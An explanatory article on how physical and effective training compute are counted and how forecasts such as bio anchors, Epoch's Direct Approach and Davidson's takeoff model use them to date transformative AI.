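# Physical compute and effective compute in AI forecasting

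## What is physical compute, and how does effective compute differ from it?

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Effective compute is that number multiplied by a factor that accounts for better algorithms and data, so that forecasters can compare training runs from different years on one scale.

Forecasters care about physical and effective compute because systems with more training compute have generally been more capable, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown at a fairly steady rate. Someone who can guess how much compute an ability requires can use that growth rate to estimate when the ability will arrive. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so the number of operations required keeps falling. Forecasters use effective compute to account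 for that fall.

A modern AI system is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The main stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process is repeated for trillions of tokens. In a second stage, post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and to perform better at particular skills, such as coding.

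Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP counts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOMs larger than one of 10²³. The physical compute of a system is the number of FLOP that chips actually performed in training it, with no adjustment for better algorithms. Other names for it are raw compute, actual compute and training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model.

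### Two ways to count

Developers sometimes publish the figure. When they do not, outsiders mostly use one of two methods. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, describes both. The European Commission (2025) also lists both in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta released enough detail to apply either method.

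The first method works from the model and its data. Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer needs two separate calculations of roughly the forward pass's size. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

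physical compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta states for pretraining. This match is weak evidence for the rule, since Meta may well have used it too.

The second method starts from the hardware:

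physical compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta reports a training time of 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, a type of AI chip from Nvidia. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice, is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs. Meta achieved 38–43%, or about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, on some 16,000 chips. Multiplying the speed per chip by the total chip-hours, converted to seconds, gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

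The second answer is about 17% higher, partly because the factor of 6 leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. The amount of computation this takes depends on the length of the text as well as on the parameters. NVIDIA's operation count for the same model, at 8,192 tokens per sequence, is 2.65 trillion FLOP per token, against 2.43 trillion using the factor of 6. The rest of the difference is probably chip time that produced no progress. Meta's engineers recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

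A gap of 17% is tiny compared with the usual uncertainty in this field. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of three either way even for its "confident" entries, and about 31 either way for "speculative" ones, including GPT-4, for which it relied on secondhand reports. Where almost nothing is public, it sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. This method overestimates the compute of models with unusually good software, so Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

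### How large training runs are now

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 13 times as much as the Llama run. A developer that publishes nothing could have trained a model with more. Epoch's figures also show that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, it grows tenfold about every 17 months.

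Developers have bought more and better chips, and they have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for roughly a third of the growth since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because there are economic reasons to think that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile.

### From physical to effective compute

Suppose a developer trains networks of one design at several scales and plots their capability against their training compute. The points form a rising line. Better software moves the line to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute. The size of that move is the software multiplier: how many times less training compute today's algorithms and data need than some reference software, for equal capability. The reference software is usually the algorithms and data of a stated year. Epoch AI, which calls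 the multiplier a "compute efficiency gain", uses it to define effective compute:

effective compute = software multiplier × physical compute

A training run's effective compute is the number of FLOP that the reference software would have needed to reach the same result. This definition relies on the assumption that software improvements reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true.

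A training run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with software 100 times as efficient as the reference, has 5 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP. Against a later reference that its software beats only tenfold, the same run has 5 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Its physical compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in both cases. An effective compute figure is therefore meaningless without a stated reference, much as an inflation-adjusted price is meaningless without a base year. Legal thresholds such as the EU's, which presumes "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP, use physical compute because regulators can count operations consistently across developers without first choosing a reference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also stresses this consistency in its *Issue Brief*.

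What belongs on which side? Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Physical compute is the number of FLOP a budget buys, so it rises with cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Effective compute multiplies physical compute by software efficiency, so it also rises when algorithms improve. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and a gain of one order of magnitude (OOM) in any factor raises effective compute by one OOM.

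Better data also counts as software under Epoch AI's definition, even though growth in the multiplier is commonly called "algorithmic progress". Llama 3 had a small software gain when Meta changed the way the model splits text into tokens, raising the average length of an English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. The model could then take in about 24% more text for the same physical compute. Improvements in utilisation count towards physical compute, even though programmers produce them, because they let the same chips perform more operations without making each operation more useful.

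Physical compute roughly tracks the cost of a training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* grants that FLOP tracks capability only "roughly", since a smaller run with good data and algorithms can beat a larger run with bad ones. Effective compute is meant to track capability, but it includes a factor that nobody can measure directly.

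### Where the count gets difficult

Even the physical count rests on conventions, and some of them decide whether an improvement looks like hardware or like software.

In reinforcement learning, which now commonly follows pretraining, developers have a model write many attempts at a problem, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These operations are part of training, but the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token doesn't fit them. Writing an attempt takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and a backward pass is needed only if the developer trains on the attempt. Chip-hours are a poor guide too, since chips run far below their peak while a model is writing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, but 5–20%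 (in the body) or 1–10% (in the appendix) for reinforcement learning. Developers seldom publish how much compute this stage uses. Epoch AI could only estimate that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. Epoch's database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so anyone comparing two models has to check whether both figures cover the same stages.

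**Failed runs and experiments.** By convention, the training compute of a model is that of the final run, the one that produced the released version. Everything before it, including trial runs, abandoned models and tests of new ideas, stays out of the count. It is most of the total. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took roughly a tenth. Denain and Wu then added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public:

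| Company | R&D compute spending | Share going to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These percentages are rough. OpenAI's total depends on press reports and a guess about its accounting, and about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training spend is for a single video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, final runs were less than half of estimated spending at three companies of very different sizes, and I see no plausible correction that would reverse this for OpenAI.

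The convention can also make effort appear to shrink. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, but its development as a whole probably took more than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips work faster on less precise numbers. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8 bits can buy up to twice the physical compute for the same money. If the lower precision makes training a little worse, the loss appears as a lower software multiplier. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) instead includes mixed-precision training among the algorithmic improvements behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model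 whose final run took 2.788 million chip-hours to Llama's 30.84 million. Measured in FLOP, any part of that elevenfold gap that came from lower precision is not a software gain, because it saved chip time without changing the number of operations.

Estimating compute from a model and its data mostly avoids the question of which chip was used. Estimates of how much compute a company has must start from hardware, so they have to account for differences between chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts all chips to "H100 equivalents". A single scale hides differences in memory and in the links between chips, which can matter as much as raw speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference (running finished models) that includes these differences. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, by this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while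 compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. In pretraining, such differences should mostly appear as higher or lower utilisation. They affect reinforcement learning more, because so much of it consists of a model writing text.

In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives a software multiplier of about 33. Including the teacher's brings the total to 103% of BERT's own compute, which eliminates the saving.

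Compute estimates for a distilled model usually leave out the teacher model's compute, so the saving is counted as software progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* raises the same problem with synthetic data, which one model writes for another to train on. The saving is real for a company that is catching up, because someone else has already trained the teacher. It is much weaker evidence of how little compute anyone could have used to reach that capability first. A forecaster who takes a multiplier from distilled models and applies it to the next frontier run will be too optimistic, unless a suitable teacher for that run already exists.

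EU rules depart from the usual practice. To decide whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose AI, they add the original model's compute to its own, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). The same small model can therefore have a far larger physical compute figure in a regulatory filing than in a research database.

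## How do bio anchors and Epoch's Direct Approach turn compute into a date?

Both forecasts start with an estimate of the training requirement, which is the number of FLOP it would take to train AI of a stated ability with the software of a reference year. The forecaster then projects how much compute the largest training run will use in each later year. The predicted date is the first year in which that compute exceeds the requirement.

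Better software can enter on either side of the comparison. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 software, and software later becomes 1,000 times as efficient. A forecaster can lower the requirement to 10²⁷ physical FLOP, or count a run of 10²⁷ physical FLOP as 10³⁰ effective FLOP. The run is just large enough either way. If R is the requirement in reference-year FLOP, C is physical compute and S is the software multiplier, then:

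C ≥ R ÷ S is the same condition as S × C ≥ R

The bio anchors report accounts for algorithmic progress by lowering the compute requirement each year, while Epoch AI's model does so by raising the supply of effective compute. Davidson, whose takeoff model extends bio anchors, treats the two methods as equivalent.

### The anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the bio anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra associates TAI with world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%.

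Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra started from quantities in biology, the "anchors". The most important is the human brain, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative network would need ten times as much, and that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled existing networks. Its training compute is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

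Seconds here are "subjective", meaning the time a human would take to do the same thinking. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A model predicting the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to master new skills over months might wait a year. With 10¹³ data points and a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A horizon of one year makes it a million times larger. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians are up to about 1.5 OOMs higher than these products.

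| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP with 2020 software) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-based network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-based network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
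| Long horizon | Brain-based network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000 because networks learn from far more data than people do. She then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, someone would already have built TAI. That moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's running at 10⁴ FLOP per second.

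The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought developers could find ways to train long-term skills using feedback that arrives after hours or days.

### The supply and the date

On the supply side, Cotra multiplied three factors, each of which grows exponentially and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists her assumptions:

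- FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, gaining at most 6 OOMs by 2100.
- Spending on the largest run rises from roughly $1 million, the cost of the largest published run at the time, towards a limit based on 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- Software halves the requirement every two to three years, for a total gain of between 1 and 5 OOMs.

The resulting median for TAI was about 2050, with a roughly 15% chance by 2036. These figures depend heavily on the inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance by 2036 was 2% under Cotra's conservative settings and 45% under her aggressive ones.

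Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for TAI to 2040, with probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think short-horizon training was more promising, and seen faster progress than she expected. In her most recent published update, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that the forecasts of software engineering ability she had made that January already felt "much too conservative". Those forecasts cover one skill over one year, so they do not translate directly into a new median for TAI.

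### Why slow software progress mattered

A halving every two to three years amounts to only about 0.12 OOMs a year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander names this low rate as the main reason the date came out too late. He draws on John Crox's comparison of the growth rates Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra and Davidson expected software to improve by about 30% a year and effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's figures are 3-fold for software and 10.7-fold for effective compute.

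Over ten years, software becomes 16 times as efficient if its efficiency improves by 32% a year, and 59,000 times as efficient if its efficiency triples each year. Software accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

The largest training runs in 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, 11 OOMs short of a requirement of 10³⁴. Closing that gap takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only about 11 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2040 because her growth curves level off. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030. However, the tripling is a disputed estimate.

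Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a system nobody had built yet. Measured in OOMs a year, her adjustment explains less than a third of the gap between her rate and a tripling every year. The rest of the gap exists because progress in the image data was already slower than a tripling. Alexander attributes this to matching AlexNet being an easy task, on which researchers had already found the simplest savings, whereas advancing the frontier is hard and leaves plenty of room to improve.

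The anchors affect the forecast less than their strangeness suggests. According to Alexander, the high and low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, replaces the brain with a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts a model's performance from its size and data. Epoch AI used the "Chinchilla" law, estimated by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

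loss = E + 306 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts human text. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss reflects how much the model's text differs from a human's. As that difference shrinks, a judge needs to read a longer passage to tell the two apart.

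Epoch AI set the requirement at the amount of compute for which that passage is as long as a scientific paper, give or take an order of magnitude. It reasoned that a model could probably do research if experts could not tell its papers from real ones, and that cheap automated research would be transformative.

This example uses middle values. Epoch AI's 80% range for the passage's length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a geometric midpoint of about 21,000. Its median guess is that human judges need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, who would therefore need about 400. If the ideal judge wants odds of 10 to 1 before deciding, the evidence must add up to 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) over those 400 tokens. The loss may therefore exceed E by about 0.006 per token. Under the formula, the network that reaches this loss with the least compute has about 8 × 10¹⁴ parameters and is trained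 on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI treats such numbers as upper bounds, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text. To correct for this, it measures the gap in orders of magnitude between each number and 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and multiplies that gap by five sevenths. In the example, the gap shrinks from 9 orders of magnitude to about 6.4, so 10³⁴ FLOP becomes about 3 × 10³¹.

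The supply side has the same three factors as Cotra's, and TAI arrives in the model when:

software multiplier × investment × FLOP per dollar > requirement

Epoch AI calls investment × FLOP per dollar "physical FLOP", and calls that figure times a multiplier for software progress "effective FLOP". It estimated that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP. If software then improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a rate Epoch AI researchers had estimated for computer vision, the multiplier reaches 100 after five years. A run of the same physical size then counts as 2.4 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured against 2023 software.

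Budgets also grow, and chips improve. Epoch AI expected spending to grow about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year until it neared a limit set by the size of the world economy. To reach the example's 3 × 10³¹ by 2029, the three factors together must produce about tenfold growth a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth in Alexander's comparison.

Epoch AI ran the calculation many times, drawing different values for each input, and counted how often supply had passed the requirement. In 2023, the model gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI warned readers not to treat these results as its overall view of when TAI will arrive. It called the factor of 53 perhaps the most subjective input, since no reliable data existed on how quickly trained judges can spot machine-written text. It also revised the spending input in October 2023, raising its range for annual growth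 from 34–91% to 146–246% after deciding to extrapolate from a broader set of training runs.

### Does the requirement exist?

Both forecasts assume that R is finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the bio anchors method in 2021. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and also expected a new paradigm that could not sensibly be called "algorithmic progress", like the change that let people build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900. If 2020 methods stop improving with more compute before they reach the required ability, R is infinite, and no finite software multiplier can relate the new methods to the old ones.

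Davidson explicitly makes the disputed assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train, with 2020 ideas, AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and that software progress only reduces that amount. He allows experts two to five years to experiment with the extra compute and design the training run. This makes the requirement more definite, but nobody can carry out the experiment needed to measure it.

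Cotra's best argument that the compute requirement is finite is that evolution, a crude search, produced human intelligence. She gave about 90% probability to 2020 methods working with 10⁴¹ FLOP or less, her estimate of the compute evolution used. One reason was that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had learned complex behaviour with less compute than all animal brains perform in a second. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to the retrospective, objects that the computation inside individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved. This is a fair criticism of the 10⁴¹ figure, but it weakens less the idea that a large enough search would succeed, though Cotra also had to assume that developers would have suitable data and environments. Even if she is right, an upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too high to imply a date this century without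 large software gains.

The Direct Approach gets a finite compute requirement because of the form of its equation. The two terms added to E shrink towards zero as the network and its data grow, so under the equation some finite training run meets any standard short of perfection. The dispute is over whether real networks would follow the curve to 10³⁴ FLOP, nine OOMs beyond the largest run of 2023.

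Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the weaknesses that critics have raised but still finds the method useful for setting limits. On his view, if scaled-up 2020 methods would produce TAI by some date, a better idea can only bring that date forward, so the report does not require TAI to come from those methods. This addresses the complaint that AI will probably arrive by another route, and Yudkowsky did expect it sooner than Cotra's median. The complaint about R remains, because an upper bound on the date still requires the old methods to work at some affordable scale.

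Events since 2020 have supported the bio anchors method more than the date it produced. Alexander finds no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict, and judges that the scaling laws have mostly held. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counters that test-time compute, which lets a trained model reason at length before it answers, improved results without a matching increase in training compute. A commenter on that post replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. A forecaster can count part of the gain as a higher software multiplier, but a requirement stated only in training FLOP leaves out the compute needed to run the model.

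Continued scaling cannot settle whether R exists, because researchers can measure a software multiplier only for abilities that both the old and new software have. Newer forecasters derive the requirement differently. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets it by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of comparing the systems with the brain. This bases the requirement on observed performance, but it is still a quantity of effective compute.

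## What does physical compute do in Davidson's takeoff model and its successors?

In bio anchors, chips and software improve and budgets grow along curves that the forecaster sets in advance. In Davidson's 2023 model, all three grow faster as AI takes over more work, including research on chips and algorithms. Besides training the largest system, physical compute in this model runs the AI workers and the experiments that researchers use to improve software.

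### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson wanted to know how long "takeoff" would last, which he defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and organisations could rearrange their work for it within a year. The model tracks what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what firms have adopted.

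In Davidson's model, the share of tasks AI can perform depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 software, AI would need 10³² FLOP to perform 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to perform all of them. The ratio between the two is called the effective FLOP gap, which here is 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude.

The evidence for that number is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. An extrapolation from brain size and IQ suggests about 2 OOMs. He considered anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

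Davidson first estimated how long the crossing would take if AI didn't help. He added the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, splitting spending into world spending on AI chips and the share of those chips that the largest run uses. He also assumed that investment accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up" to its potential. His growth rates are continuous, so 31% a year means multiplying by e^0.31, or about 1.36, each year.

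| What grows | Rate after "wake up" | Contribution over 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run's share of the world's AI chips | 72% a year, up to a cap | 1.0 OOM |
| World spending on AI chips | 22% a year | 0.7 OOMs |
| FLOP per dollar | About 23% a year at first, then faster | 1.3 OOMs |
| Software | 31% a year | 1.0 OOM |

The larger share of chips contributes 1 OOM and then nothing more. The other factors together grow by about 0.4 OOMs a year, so the remaining 3 OOMs take 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. The table's figures for spending and software come from compounding his rates, and its figure for FLOP per dollar is the remainder.

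Physical compute therefore accounts for about 3 of the 4 OOMs. This share depends on the slow software progress that Davidson took from Cotra. If software efficiency tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates, software alone would contribute about 3.6 OOMs in the same 7.5 years.

### Adding automation

The full model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, converts that into the share of tasks AI can do, and estimates how much AI labour adds to the economy and to research on chips and software. It then updates the three factors and repeats the cycle.

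Automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people can concentrate on the other half. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output about eightfold, with the tasks that still need people preventing a larger increase. He applies the same logic to research.

The full model treats investment more carefully than the simple calculation, and without automation its takeoff lasts about 12 years. Automation cuts this to about 5. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median takeoff lasted about 3 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is below 5 partly because he excluded combinations of inputs under which AI could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, which left a median gap of 3.3 OOMs. In some runs, research was also easier to automate than other work.

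One weakness is that the gap affects the requirements for the easiest tasks, which it shouldn't. The model's code calculates the requirement for every share of tasks from two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². The gap widens to 7 OOMs, and the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. Investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster only became more pessimistic about the hardest tasks.

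A defender can reply that the spacing is easy to change and has little effect on the length of takeoff. In a test with almost no gap, a different spacing changed the length of takeoff by only about 0.1 years, but it moved the date of full automation by about two years. The problem is therefore more serious for predicting dates than for predicting the length of takeoff.

### Why researchers need chips

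Software research in Davidson's model uses thinking, by people or AI, and physical compute for experiments. Suppose a company's chips can test 100 ideas a month. With a thousand times as many researchers, the company would have better ideas but could still test only 100. The researchers could get more out of the chips by choosing tests more carefully, stopping failing tests early or learning more from small ones. The main dispute about whether AI research could speed itself up is over how far such measures can replace chips.

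Automated AI researchers are unlikely to be scarce. Davidson estimates that by the time someone trains AI able to do all cognitive tasks, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it. He expected software progress to keep accelerating after that point, but said that expensive experiments and months-long training runs, among other things, could stop the acceleration.

### What the successors changed

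Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps most of this structure, including a compute requirement derived as in bio anchors and a gap between partial and full automation. Its main addition is that investment responds to the economy inside the model, with a cost for expanding quickly. Davidson had admitted that his own rules for spending before and after "wake up" were makeshift.

According to AI Futures Project, *GATE*'s median settings put human-level AI in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave a date in the early 2040s. With newer data on compute and algorithms, its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, in line with Crox's result of 2030.

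In the AI Futures Project's own model, from December 2025, the forecasters extrapolate the training requirement from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The forecasters relate time horizons to effective compute and guess the horizon of an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a company with it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They then extend the trend to that horizon to estimate the effective compute required.

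The model divides physical compute among training, experiments and running AI coders. Its predecessor counted only labour as an input to software research. Adding experiment compute moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later, and slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another year.

Newer data then led forecasters to move their dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed.

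That second change shows how much depends on judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In a mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement, by extrapolating either how much AI speeds up programmers or AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

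The update also made the model simulate training runs explicitly, because a better algorithm has no effect on AI abilities until someone trains an AI system with it. This slowed the simulated takeoff somewhat. The project's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of effective compute, partly because the forecasters find the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". Epoch AI compiles the index from many benchmarks.

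### Could software accelerate with no new chips?

Suppose AI has automated AI research and the supply of chips stops growing. Better software makes the AI researchers more numerous or more capable, and they improve the software further. But good ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before.

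Davidson and Houlden simulated this case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assumed r falls to zero as software approaches its physical limits, 6 to 16 OOMs away. They also assumed full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

They found a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a 1,000-fold increase. With physical compute constant, all of that increase would have to come from the software multiplier.

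The result depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden set this elasticity to 1, which means that more labour always helps, although doubling labour alone less than doubles research output. Below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute caps research output, however many researchers there are. Acceleration would then require each advance in software to make the next proportional advance easier. If that were true, human researchers could already have started an explosion without AI.

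Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by shifting their spending towards compute, that would suggest compute can replace labour. This version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for acceleration at fixed compute to be plausible.

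The second version measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra experiments. Better software would not help either, because it makes experiments and the largest run more efficient by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

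Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that fraction would not distort the estimates, but changes in the fraction over time would, especially in the second version, where training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The data for that version therefore contain almost no independent information about how many experiments companies ran.

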